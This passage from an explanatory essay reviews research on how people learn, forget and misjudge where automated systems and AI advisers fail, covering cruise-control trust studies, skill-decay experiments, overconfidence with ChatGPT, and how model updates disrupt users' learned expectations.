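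The 22 drivers in the first study rated their trust before and after every drive, covering general trust and how competent and predictable the system seemed. Average trust rose a little during each of the first four drives and fell a little between drives, with the drops getting smaller as the study went on. The 23 drivers in the second study showed a similar pattern, with the drops mostly following the first two drives.

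These slips appear in the averages, but Nkusi and colleagues didn't test them separately. They found that the change in ratings during a drive varied significantly from drive to drive. However, the system failed near the end of the fifth drive, so ratings fell instead of rising as usual, and that alone might explain the result. It is clearer that drivers in the first study started the fourth and fifth drives with more trust than they had at the start of the first drive.

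Even if the slips are real, they may have causes other than forgetting. Drivers may rate the car higher just after a smooth drive than just before the next one. The experimenters also reminded drivers before every drive that they were responsible for monitoring the car, which may have lowered their ratings. A driver could trust the car slightly less on Wednesday while remembering exactly what it did on Monday. The experimenters didn't ask drivers to predict what the system would do, so the study can't distinguish lower trust from forgetting.

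The second study added announced limits, situations the system can't handle but warns about. Five times in each drive, the car displayed a message, sounded a signal and handed back control four seconds later. It always did this at certain junctions, and on some drives it also did so in heavy rain or when a postal van blocked part of the lane. Trust averaged 3.21 in this group, compared with 3.54 in the group whose system had no such limits.

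Nkusi and colleagues conclude that meeting the limits kept drivers' expectations realistic. But the second group already trusted the system less before the first drive, when they hadn't yet met any of the limits on the route. The difference between the groups was 0.74 standard deviations before the first drive and 0.86 before the fifth, and it did not change significantly over the sessions. The researchers had recruited the groups for separate studies several months apart and hadn't assigned people to them at random. So unless the second group's introduction to the system had already made them wary, much of the difference in trust probably came from differences between the drivers themselves.

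### The failure in the last drive

About 19 minutes into the fifth drive, both groups encountered a silent failure, in which the system gave no warning and still appeared to be working. A construction barrier blocked the lane, and a sign 50 metres before it lowered the speed limit to 10 km/h. The car did not slow down or change lanes. A driver passing the sign at 30 km/h had just under six seconds to act.

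| Response to the failure | No announced limits (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign | 19 (86%) | 15 (65%) |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 (36%) | 4 (17%) |
| Collided | 2 (9%) | 1 (4%) |

The result in the top row is less serious than it sounds, because the sign marks where the failure became noticeable. A driver who waited there for a second to see whether the car would brake counts as late. The near-collisions are more worrying, since an attentive driver had time to avoid them.

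Drivers who had met announced limits reacted sooner (p = 0.039). If someone picked one driver from each group at random, the one who had met limits would have been quicker about 67% of the time, although the confidence interval runs from 51% to 84%. The counts in the table are too small to add much. The groups also differed in other ways that could have affected their reactions. For example, 35% of the second group drove every day, compared with 14% of the first.

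If the announced limits did help, it isn't clear what the drivers carried over from the earlier sessions. They had never seen the system fail silently, so they can't have been remembering this situation. They may have learned that the car has weaknesses and watched it more closely. But they had also taken back control about 20 times in the first four drives, and that practice could have made them faster whatever they believed about the system. They looked at the instrument display more than the first group did, which Nkusi and colleagues count as better monitoring. However, the takeover messages appeared on that display, so the drivers may sometimes have been checking for a warning, which would not have helped in a silent failure.

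The failure came in the last session, so nobody knows what the drivers would have remembered of it two days later. Ebinger and colleagues found that trust had begun to rise again 10 seconds after the second of two failures, but they followed drivers only until the end of that drive. Nkusi and colleagues list the lasting effects of a failure as an open question.

### Warnings that experience never confirms

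Drivers can also lose knowledge they had before their first session. *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013) studied this in the 51 simulator drivers who had started with a correct description of cruise control, an incomplete one, or one that warned of too many problems.

Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that the three groups' mental models moved towards that of the correctly informed group. People who had read nothing about the system's problems added the ones they met, while problems that people had read about but never experienced tended to drop out. The change also affected drivers' behaviour. By the second drive, people who had expected non-existent problems were already less cautious about doing a side task in the situations where they had expected them.

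This result could reflect either learning or forgetting. Suppose the description warns a driver that the cruise control loses track of the car ahead in tunnels. If she drives through five tunnels and the system keeps track in all of them, she should worry less about tunnels, and if she does, she has learned something. If her route has no tunnels and she stops worrying anyway, she has forgotten the warning, because nothing has contradicted it. The Beta–Bernoulli benchmark distinguishes the two cases. If she starts with a 20% expectation that the system will work in a tunnel, held with a strength of 10 imaginary rounds, five successes raise it to 47%. With no tunnels, it stays at 20% however far she drives.

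In the simulator experiment, the extra warnings were false, so drivers who dropped them understood the system more accurately. More troublingly, drivers in the ten-drive road study by Beggiato and colleagues also forgot real limits that were described in the owner's manual but that they never encountered on the road. That study had only 15 drivers and one route, so it can't show how often such forgetting happens.

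One explanation comes from the theory of competing memories. Suppose the clerk's employer gives her a list of ten weaknesses in the adviser, and she runs into three of them every week. Those three become easier to recall, and the other seven become harder. But she needs the list most for those seven, since ordinary work would have taught her the other three.

Walker and colleagues accept that drivers forget the system limits they don't encounter, but they also argue that varied experience helps drivers judge unfamiliar situations. A driver who has forgotten the manual's warning about motorcycles might still guess that the system has trouble with them after seeing it lose track of a car on a tight bend. Whether she guesses right depends on how similar the two weaknesses are.

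Understanding can also keep improving across sessions if each session supplies reminders. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS*, a study of driver assistance systems, drivers used adaptive cruise control in four simulator sessions that included situations at the edge of what it could handle. One group met only routine situations of this kind, and the other also met rare ones. Both groups kept improving on a test of their knowledge of how the system works. This rules out a large net loss between sessions, but a driver's total score can rise even if the driver forgets one or two of the system's limits, and those limits may matter more for safety than the total.

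Beggiato's remedy is to remind drivers of the system's limits from time to time, for instance on the car's display. He also recommends telling people about every potential problem at the start, since over-warning lowered trust only temporarily in his simulator study. A longer initial list makes the reminders more important, because it includes more problems that drivers are unlikely to encounter and will forget without reminders.

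### Gaps of weeks and months

We found no study that measured how much people forget about an AI teammate's error boundary over months. Researchers have barely begun to study shorter gaps in work with human-AI teams. The spacecraft experiment and the five-week classroom study both had breaks between sessions, but neither tested people's predictions before and after a break. Nkusi and colleagues describe such studies as scarce even for driving automation, where most of the repeated-session research has been done.

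There is much more evidence about skills that people stop practising, but it applies to the clerk indirectly. After a long break, she may remember that the adviser is bad at handwritten water-damage claims but have become worse at settling them herself, so knowing when to override it helps her less. The skills research covers this decline in her own ability. We can only guess how well it predicts whether she will forget the adviser's weaknesses.

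Skills can fade within weeks. The review *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes two studies in which people practised an exercise on a robotic-surgery simulator until they were proficient, then stopped for 6 weeks in one study and 12 in the other. When they came back, they were slower and less accurate and made more errors. A surgical robot carries out the surgeon's own movements, so these people lost skill with a tool and had no partner's judgment to remember.

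Testing people repeatedly during a long gap makes forgetting harder to measure, because every test is also practice. To account for this, Pool and co-authors taught 38 beginners to control the roll and pitch of a simulated aircraft, then split them into three matched groups. One group was tested again only after six months, another after three and six months, and the third after two, four and six. If the groups differ at six months, the earlier tests have probably slowed the forgetting. A study of AI teammates would need a similar design, because quizzing the same clerks every month on where the adviser fails might help them remember what they would otherwise forget.

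Frank and Kluge measured forgetting over two weeks, and also tried to prevent it. Their 240 participants learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant, a job of at least 13 steps that operators rarely have to do. It resembles the position of someone who takes over from automation only now and then. In the first week, people trained for two hours. In the second, three-quarters of them had a half-hour refresher. In the third, everyone tried to start the plant without help. There were three versions of the task, with 80 people learning each. This table gives the average litres of purified gas produced, first in each person's best attempt at the end of training and then in the first attempt at the retest:

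| Task | No refresher | Practice refresher |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of steps | 337 to 83 (25% kept) | 329 to 207 (63%) |
| Later steps depend on a temperature | 396 to 19 (5%) | 378 to 106 (28%) |
| Two sequences at once | 490 to 44 (9%) | 435 to 294 (68%) |

The measure makes the losses look larger than they are. It compares the best of four attempts with the next attempt, which would usually be worse even if nobody forgot anything. Output also exaggerates forgetting because a wrong step can leave the plant producing little or nothing. In the fixed-order task, people without a refresher made 11% of the possible mistakes at the end of training and 53% at the retest, so they still had a good part of the procedure right when their output had fallen by three-quarters. Results also varied widely between people, with output at the retest in that group ranging from nothing to 300 litres.

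The comparison between groups is fairer, since Frank and Kluge scored everyone the same way. People who had practised again did much better on average, although they had also used the plant a week more recently. In the task where later steps depended on a temperature, the three refresher groups combined didn't produce significantly more than the group that had no refresher.

Some refreshers worked better than others. One group had a single attempt at starting the plant, without the manual and under some pressure to get it right. Another did written exercises, such as putting the steps in order and finding mistakes in a list. A third practised four times with the manual open. This group made the fewest mistakes in all three tasks, but the extra attempts may have helped them rather than the method. The written exercises gave mixed results. In the task with two sequences at once, people who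 did them produced 157 litres, compared with 44 for people who had no refresher. In the task that depended on a temperature, they produced less than one litre.

That is some reason to doubt reminders on a car's display, which are more like a written exercise than practice. Remembering that cruise control may not detect a stationary car is easier than carrying out 13 steps in order and on time, so a sentence on a screen might be enough. But the driver also has to think of the sentence when the stationary car appears, and reading it at the start of a trip gives her no practice at that.

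A review of research on complex skills, summarised by Ruhr-University Bochum (2022), found that even minor refreshers have an effect. People also retain more if they get feedback while they first learn, or if the training directs their gaze to the relevant information. More able, motivated and experienced learners tend to keep their skills longer. The clerk's employer can't do much about her ability, but during her first weeks with the adviser it can make sure she hears how claims turned out.

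A refresher for the clerk could be a short set of old claims, including the rare kinds the adviser gets wrong. She would predict whether each recommendation was right before seeing the outcome. The set would need a much higher share of wrong recommendations than her normal work, or she would spend most of the exercise on claims that taught her nothing. If half the recommendations in the set were wrong, she would need to know that, or she might return to work expecting the adviser to be wrong half the time.

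## Whether long experience makes people accurate or only confident

A refresher exercise can include the rare claims that the adviser gets wrong, but the clerk may see very few of them in ordinary work. Each claim that goes smoothly gives her a little more reason to trust the adviser but teaches her almost nothing about the cases it can't handle. Her confidence can therefore grow much faster than her knowledge of when the adviser fails.

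### How long a rare failure can stay hidden

Suppose the adviser fails on a share q of claims, and each claim is independent of the others. The chance that one claim brings no failure is 1 − q, so the chance that n claims bring none is (1 − q)^n. For the clerk to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this has to fall to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

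n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

If the adviser fails once in 20 claims, she needs 59 claims. If it fails once in 1,000, she needs 2,995, which is about 60 working days at 50 claims a day.

When q is small, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is roughly 3/q. After n claims without a failure, the clerk can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of runs of that length. Seeing 300 claims without a failure would barely help her tell an adviser that fails once in 1,000 claims from one that fails once in 10,000, because the worse adviser has a 74% chance of such a run and the better one has a 97% chance.

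A single failure rarely reveals a pattern. If the clerk needed to see nine failures, about as many as the worker in the assembly-line game, and the adviser failed once in 1,000 claims, the clerk would have to go through 9,000 claims on average.

These figures are too optimistic if claims aren't independent. Suppose similar claims arrive in batches of ten, and the adviser gets each batch entirely right or entirely wrong. Then 3,000 claims count as only 300 independent cases, and if she sees no failures, she can rule out only failure rates above 1%, rather than those above 0.1%. The same is true of a driver who commutes on the same road every day, because the trips aren't independent either.

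### Complacency makes the wait longer

The formula also holds only if the clerk notices every failure. If the adviser fails once in 20 claims but she checks only one claim in ten, chosen at random, she will discover a failure about once in 200 claims. She would then need 598 claims, not 59, for a 95% chance of discovering one. Checking less also means she finds fewer failures, so she sees less reason to check.

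Complacency means watching a system less closely than its failures warrant because it has worked well so far. It can be hard to distinguish from a sensible decision to check less. Suppose checking a claim costs $5 of the clerk's time and a missed error costs $1,000. Checking every claim is then worthwhile only if the adviser gets more than 0.5% of them wrong. To be reasonably sure the error rate is lower than that, she would have to check about 600 claims without finding an error. If she stops after 60, the rate could still be 5%, ten times the break-even rate.

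Some evidence from driving fits this pattern. In the five-drive study, most drivers responded late to the silent failure after four drives without one. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (Huang, He and colleagues) cites work by Noble and colleagues (2021) in which drivers who didn't know their system's limits paid less attention to the road. It isn't clear which came first, since drivers may see no need to watch because they don't know the limits, or may never learn the limits because they don't watch.

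### Six months with a new car

In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) recruited 39 drivers who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks. The drivers answered 23 questions about the system at the start, after 2, 4, 8 and 16 weeks, and at six months. Eight questions covered what the system does and 15 covered its limits. For the 20 true-or-false questions, drivers also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 (none) to 4 (high). The researchers dropped two people who repeatedly failed to report their mileage, leaving 37.

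The average score rose from 68.6% to 74.9%, and average confidence rose from 70.6% to 84.1%. Drivers answered nearly 90% of the questions about the system's functions correctly at the start, so the improvement came from the questions about its limits. Their score on those rose from 57.5% to 65.9%, or roughly one more right answer out of 15. The rise in confidence was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the rises in the overall score (p = 0.08) and the score on limits (p = 0.07) were not.

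Most of the learning happened early. By the fourth week, drivers scored 64.5% on questions about limits. Over the next 20 weeks, their score rose only 1.4 points, while their confidence rose another 4.7 points. Answering the same questions six times may also have made them more confident, and the study had no comparison group that took the test repeatedly without driving the car.

The confidence percentages aren't probabilities. Carney and colleagues divided the average rating by four, so a driver with no confidence in any answer would score 25%, and one with moderate confidence in every answer would score 75%. An average confidence of 84.1% with a score of 74.9% therefore doesn't mean that drivers were overconfident by nine points. It is more informative to compare drivers with each other, and the researchers did this by sorting them into four groups according to their scores and confidence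 at six months:

| Group at six months | Drivers | Final score | Change in score (points) | Final confidence | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, high confidence | 10 | 90.5% | +15.2 | 93.6% | +19.2 |
| High score, lower confidence | 8 | 87.5% | +25.0 | 75.0% | +2.8 |
| Low score, high confidence | 12 | 67.0% | −3.6 | 89.8% | +18.5 |
| Low score, low confidence | 7 | 51.6% | −11.2 | 71.1% | +8.9 |

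Almost a third of the drivers ended up with low scores and high confidence. They got a third of the questions wrong but were nearly as confident as the drivers who got nine out of ten right. Confidence rose by about the same amount in both groups, although one group's score had risen by 15 points and the other's had slipped. Carney and colleagues note that Lenneman and colleagues (2020) had found a similar group and called them "misinformed".

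The finding that low scorers didn't improve is less solid, because the researchers grouped drivers by their final scores. Even if nobody learned anything and luck moved each score up or down by a few questions, drivers who guessed well on the last test would land in the high-scoring groups and seem to have improved, while those who guessed badly would seem to have got worse. Luck probably doesn't explain everything, since a gain of 25 points is nearly six questions. But grouping drivers by their first scores would have been a fairer way to find out who learns.

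### Knowing the limits and reacting to them

At the end of the six months, 27 of the owners drove in a simulator. COVID-19 restrictions kept most of the others from taking part. The researchers analysed three situations in which the cruise control didn't respond and the driver had to act: a slow motorcycle, roadworks, and a car ahead that had drifted towards the shoulder. Drivers with higher scores on the final test did not react significantly faster in any of them.

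Carney and colleagues plausibly blame the small sample. With 27 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between scores and reaction times only if the true correlation is about 0.5 or stronger. When the researchers added drivers from an earlier study, higher scores went with faster reactions in all three situations. However, the earlier study used screening and training to create one group with a strong understanding of the system and another with a weak one. If the training also prepared people to react, the difference between the two groups could by itself produce the correlation. The combined result therefore doesn't show that ordinary owners who know more react sooner.

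The comparison with the earlier groups also gives some idea of how much six months of ownership helps. The owners understood the system better than the weak group but worse than the strong group. They reacted to the drifting car about as fast as the strong group, but more slowly to the motorcycle. *Longer-term exposure vs training*, the journal version of the study by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey, describes the strong group's introduction to the system as short but extensive. That suggests a good introduction can teach more than months of use, though screening also helped to make that group strong. The owners didn't drive in the simulator at the start, so it isn't known whether six months of ownership made them react any faster.

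### Wrong ideas that survive daily use

People can settle on a wrong idea of a system within days. In *Designer Driving*, Kazi, Stanton and colleagues had 15 students drive a simulator with adaptive cruise control for five minutes a day on ten days. The system always worked for one group, failed on five days for another, and failed every day for the rest. When it failed, the car suddenly accelerated once it passed 50 mph.

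Over the ten days, trust rose among students whose system always worked but stayed at "moderate", the middle of a five-point scale, among those whose system failed every day. Kazi and colleagues consider this far too high for a system they describe as 0% reliable. But their trust score averaged ten ratings, including one for predictability, and the failure was predictable because the car accelerated every time it passed 50 mph. The system also apparently worked at lower speeds. With so few students, the groups' ratings differed significantly on only one of the ten days, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

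The students' daily diagrams of how the system worked are more revealing. The students made them using notes with the names of its features, and the researchers had added notes for two features it didn't have, satellite navigation and an anti-crash system. A third of the diagrams included the anti-crash system, although the manual said that cruise control was not one. Some students explained this by saying that the car had slowed down when they came up behind another. When they crashed, which could have taught them that no such system existed, they wrote in their diaries that it had malfunctioned.

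Students whose system always worked tended to stop changing their diagrams by the fourth day, whether or not the diagrams were correct. By then they had spent only about 25 minutes with the system, including practice. Some may have copied the previous day's drawing to finish quickly. Even so, the group shows that someone can know how often a system works but misunderstand what it does. Their trust was justified as long as they didn't need the car to prevent a crash.

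Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues also found that experience didn't remove the risk. Their 26 participants, some of whom already used adaptive cruise control, drove once with it and once without, and on both drives came upon a car stopped in their lane. Both experienced users and beginners had a higher risk of collision with cruise control on. The two groups may have differed in other ways, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign experience. But regular use had not taught the experienced group to handle a stopped car as safely with cruise control as without it.

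Surveys of owners show that many people use a driver-assistance system regularly without discovering limits that its manufacturer already knows about. Huang and colleagues review several of these surveys. In one, by Jenness and colleagues (2008), 72% of owners were unaware of some critical limits of their cruise control. In a later survey by DeGuzman and Donmez (2021), 47% of owners still had misconceptions about it, such as believing that it copes well with bends or stationary vehicles. Huang and colleagues also surveyed 287 users of driver assistance in China and classed only 9% as having a relatively strong understanding of the basic functions. They reached that figure by sorting respondents into clusters, so other researchers might draw the line elsewhere. Each survey was taken at one moment, so it doesn't measure how much drivers had learned since buying their cars.

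### Six months with ChatGPT

There is much less long-term evidence on language models. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. Between the first and last surveys, the share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, and respondents' average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale.

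In each survey, participants also worked on four mathematical problems and could consult ChatGPT. The hardest asked for the most profitable plan within certain constraints. In the last survey, 93.8% of those who rated their answer to it thought it was correct, but only 47.8% of the submitted answers were. The true gap is probably smaller, because the two percentages seem to describe different groups. Only those who had used ChatGPT rated their answers, and the percentages match 15 of 16 people and 11 of 23. Even if all 11 correct answers came from the 16 who gave ratings, only 69% of that group were right, and at least four of the 15 who thought their answer was correct were wrong.

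The study can't show that six months of use made people overconfident. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and because some people left and others joined, the changes may reflect who answered. Students made up 43% of the first group and 61% of the last. The study had no control group, and Hümmer and colleagues didn't test the changes for statistical significance. ChatGPT may also have improved over the six months, so a higher reliability rating could be accurate.

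The share of participants who believed that all of AI's results on simple problems were correct rose from 22% to 48%. For difficult problems it rose from 16% to 36%, but for complex problems it was about 5% in both the first and last surveys. So participants seem to have known in general that AI makes mistakes on complex problems, but most of them still believed the particular answer they were given.

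The way language models express confidence makes such mistakes harder to spot. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated an average confidence of 88% when 79% of their answers were right, and that their confidence fell too little as questions got harder. A user who relies on a model's stated confidence will therefore get too little warning on hard questions. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that fluent explanations can also make people think they understand a subject better than they do. But overconfident people may also rely on AI too little. The paper cites an experiment with 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

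### Judging how much the AI helps

People also form beliefs about how much time an AI saves them. These beliefs can stay wrong even when people know exactly how long each task took, because they almost never find out how long the same task would have taken without the AI.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this with 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after finishing the tasks they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, so doing the work had corrected only 4 points of a 43-point error.

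Most of the developers had used language models for tens or hundreds of hours, but fewer than half had used Cursor, the AI code editor they mainly worked with in the study. So they were experts at the work but only moderately experienced with the AI.

The slowdown result is out of date. METR, the AI evaluation organisation that ran the trial, repeated it with newer tools. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% among returning developers and by 4% among new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect, but METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up, and that the true effect could be much larger for the developers and tasks that selection kept out of the experiment. METR still warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

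In a survey that METR published in May, technical workers said that AI made them about three times as fast and increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the effects are that large. Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, possibly because they had in mind earlier findings like the developers' 43-point error. If so, reading about a measured result tempered their estimates in a way that daily use of AI did not. But METR's staff may also do work that AI helps with less.

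In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said that AI tools had made them more productive. Logs showed that the amount AI users typed grew by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for developers who didn't use AI. Activity logs don't settle whether developers judge their own productivity accurately, because someone can type more code without finishing more work.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar misjudgment on much simpler tasks, such as adding two numbers or writing a thank-you message. People predicted that using an AI chatbot would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. They predicted their time alone well (99 seconds predicted, 94 actual) but underestimated their time with AI (43 seconds predicted, 86 actual). Writing the prompt took more than half of those 86 seconds.

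In another of their experiments, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do two alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, although people who used AI for them took about 7 seconds longer.

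Two tasks are not long experience, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept using AI out of inertia. Most participants in both groups still leaned towards the correct view that working alone was faster. But the experiment shows how a little experience can make people's beliefs less accurate. Those who started with AI learned what using it was like without seeing how quickly they could have finished alone. Someone who uses AI for every email could go years without making that comparison.

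### When experience does teach

There is also good evidence that people learn a system's limits when they run into them. In the assembly-line game, players who saw the outcome of every round learned Marvin's error boundary unless his errors were too noisy. The drivers in the AAA Foundation's simulator study improved steadily over four sessions. The sessions were about a week apart, and each included five planned events, many at the edge of what the cruise control could handle (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety fact sheet, 2026). An owner driving on ordinary roads might take months to encounter as many such events.

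Drivers say much the same about how they learned. Carney and colleagues cite focus groups by Jenness and colleagues (2019), in which several owners said they had learned the most from experimenting with the system and encountering its limits on the road. They also cite a study by Novakazi and colleagues (2020), which combined driving records from 132 people with interviews of 12 and found that situations that challenged drivers' understanding helped to correct it. These accounts agree with the experiments, though people aren't always good judges of what they learned from.

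In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), an interview study of ChatGPT users, some participants expected high accuracy at first but became cautious after noticing errors. They recognised errors more easily in subjects they already knew. One participant sometimes suspected an error because of odd phrasing, but this doesn't work when a wrong answer is well written.

People who learn mainly from the errors they can recognise can end up trusting an AI more in subjects where it is less accurate. Suppose a lawyer asks a language model 50 questions about law and 50 about medicine. It gets 5 of the legal answers wrong, and she notices 4 of those. It gets 10 of the medical answers wrong, and she notices 1. As far as she can tell, the model is 92% accurate on law and 98% accurate on medicine, when the true figures are 90% and 80%. She therefore trusts it more on medicine, though it does worse there.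 Another thousand questions would only make her surer of this judgement, unless someone told her which medical answers were wrong.

Whether long experience makes people accurate about where a system fails therefore depends less on its length than on whether they meet the same kind of failure repeatedly, notice it, and blame the right cause. If failures are rare, people may judge the system's average reliability correctly without knowing when it fails. If failures are common but go unnoticed, people will misjudge the average too. If people notice a failure but misunderstand it, as the students who imagined an anti-crash system did, they can keep a wrong idea however often it proves wrong.

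The same clerk can be accurate about one part of her work and merely confident about another. If her AI adviser wrongly rejects a few water-damage claims every week, the customers will complain, and she will probably learn to check those claims. If it wrongly approves two boat claims a year, nobody will complain, and after ten years she may feel as sure about boat claims as about water-damage claims.

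## What happens to a learned model when the AI changes

The clerk's ten years of experience are useful only while the adviser keeps making the same kinds of mistake. Most of the studies so far kept the AI fixed, although researchers in the five-week classroom study revised their agent after its first session. In practice, developers often update AI systems that people already use. A new version of the adviser might handle water-damage claims well but start to fail on hail claims. The clerk's performance would then fall back towards its starting level, because she would still be checking the advice on water damage and accepting bad advice on hail.

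Long experience can slow relearning. Suppose the clerk starts with an expectation of 80%, held with a strength of 10 imaginary rounds, and then sees the adviser get 90 hail claims right in a row. Under the Beta–Bernoulli benchmark, she should now expect it to be right on 98% of hail claims. If an update makes it wrong on half of them, she will need another 92 hail claims before her expectation falls to 75%. A new colleague who starts at 80% with the same strength would reach 75% after two.

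In the benchmark, the adviser's accuracy never changes, so if the clerk knows about the update, she should give less weight to what she saw before it. People tend to give recent outcomes extra weight, which would help her. But if nobody tells her about the update, she has no reason to discount her earlier experience. Even if she knows, she has to guess which of her old expectations to drop.

### An update halfway through the game

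*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports the main experiment on this question. Participants played the assembly-line game, in which they either accept Marvin's recommendation or compute the right answer themselves. Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 rounds. The researchers then replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time for another 75 rounds.

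For one group, the rule describing Marvin's errors stayed the same. A second group received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, if Marvin had failed on blue squares, he might now fail only on small ones. A third group received an incompatible update, after which Marvin failed on some objects he used to get right. The rule grew from two features to three in both updated groups, so its length can't explain the difference between them.

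The compatible update improved workers' scores. Workers with the incompatible update did worse than workers whose Marvin had never changed, even though their Marvin was more accurate. Their scores fell after the update and levelled off again as they learned the new rule.

The adviser was 85% accurate, so workers had about 11 errors to learn from in the last 75 rounds. Relearning could take many more rounds with a more accurate adviser. The experiment also included only one update, so it can't show whether people who have been through several get better at relearning or stop trying to learn the rule.

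### How many of the errors are new

Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves the old version's successes with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

The score is 1 if the update introduces no new errors, and 0 if the new version is wrong on everything the old one got right. Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new version is right on 85, but 10 of the new version's errors are on cases the old one got right:

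| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 |

The compatibility score is 70/80 = 0.875. Accuracy alone doesn't determine it. With the same rise from 80% to 85%, anywhere from none to all of the new version's 15 errors could be on cases the old version got right, so the score could range from 65/80 = 0.8125 to 1.

Those 10 new errors can be costly under the game's payoffs. A player who knew the old version's errors perfectly would earn $3.20 per 100 rounds. If she doesn't notice the update, she keeps accepting the same 80 recommendations, of which 10 are now wrong, and earns only $1.20. If she learned the new version's errors perfectly, she would earn $3.40. The update can raise her earnings by at most 20 cents per 100 rounds, but it costs her $2.00 per 100 rounds until she starts to adapt. If she took 60 rounds to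 notice the change and then understood the new version immediately, she would need another 600 rounds to make up the loss. The update would pay off sooner if the penalty for mistakes were smaller.

An update with a high compatibility score can still cause a serious problem. Bansal and colleagues describe a doctor who has learned to trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. Even if the old version was right in both of the cases out of 100 that the new one gets wrong, the compatibility score is 93/95, or about 0.98. But both errors fall on patients for whom the doctor has learned to accept the system's advice. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define local compatibility, which requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was right and the person trusted it.

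To measure how compatible a model is with its earlier version after ordinary retraining, the researchers trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. They did this with two types of model on three tasks: predicting reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans. The second model always performed better, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, with the lowest from one of the models that predicted hospital deaths.

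A score of 0.40 means that the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one got right. If the old model was right about a fraction a of patients, the new one was right about at most 1 − 0.6a. So the new model's yes-or-no predictions can be at least as accurate only if the old model was right about no more than 62.5% of patients. Either the old model was poor, or the new one made less accurate yes-or-no predictions but was better at ranking patients by risk, which is what the researchers' performance measure assessed. Neither case is much like an update to a system that a hospital already relies on.

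Developers can make updates more compatible by adding a penalty during retraining for errors on examples that the old version got right. In the three tasks, this could improve compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance, though very high compatibility reduced performance more. Developers could also retrain users, but Bansal and colleagues point out that this may be impractical if updates are frequent, change a great deal or are hard to summarise in terms people understand.

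### Whether people can tell that an update made things worse

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that "update opacity", the difficulty of understanding how and why an update has changed a system, slows relearning and leads to avoidable mistakes. An experiment suggests that even seeing the old and new versions side by side may not be enough to understand what changed.

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) analysed the choices of 280 people who corrected a software agent as it collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the software selected a new version of the agent. The researchers warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse. Three of the four groups then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep.

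Some participants watched both versions of the agent on the board they had just corrected. When an update had made the agent worse on average across 18 test boards, they chose the better version only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants who watched the versions on a board where their scores differed most did much better, choosing correctly 72.7% of the time.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor result to a tendency to assume that updates help. That is probably part of the cause, but the demonstration could also be misleading. An update can improve the agent on the board that prompted the corrections and make it worse on others. Similarly, if the clerk tested a new version of her adviser only on claims that the old version got wrong, she would see the errors it had fixed but none of the new ones. A case where the versions differ greatly by the user's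 own standards would be more revealing, but this demonstration is harder to arrange because the developer has to find such a case.

People may also react to changes that don't affect an AI's accuracy. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) changed an AI's explanations partway through two experiments, one on identifying poisonous mushrooms and one on predicting loan defaults, but gave every group the same advice. Participants noticed the new explanations but showed no reliable sign of following the advice more or less often because of them. In the loan experiment, where people had some relevant knowledge, their reported trust changed with how well the new explanations fitted what they already believed. A trust score could therefore rise or fall after an update even if the error boundary hadn't moved.

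### When a company replaces a familiar language model

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

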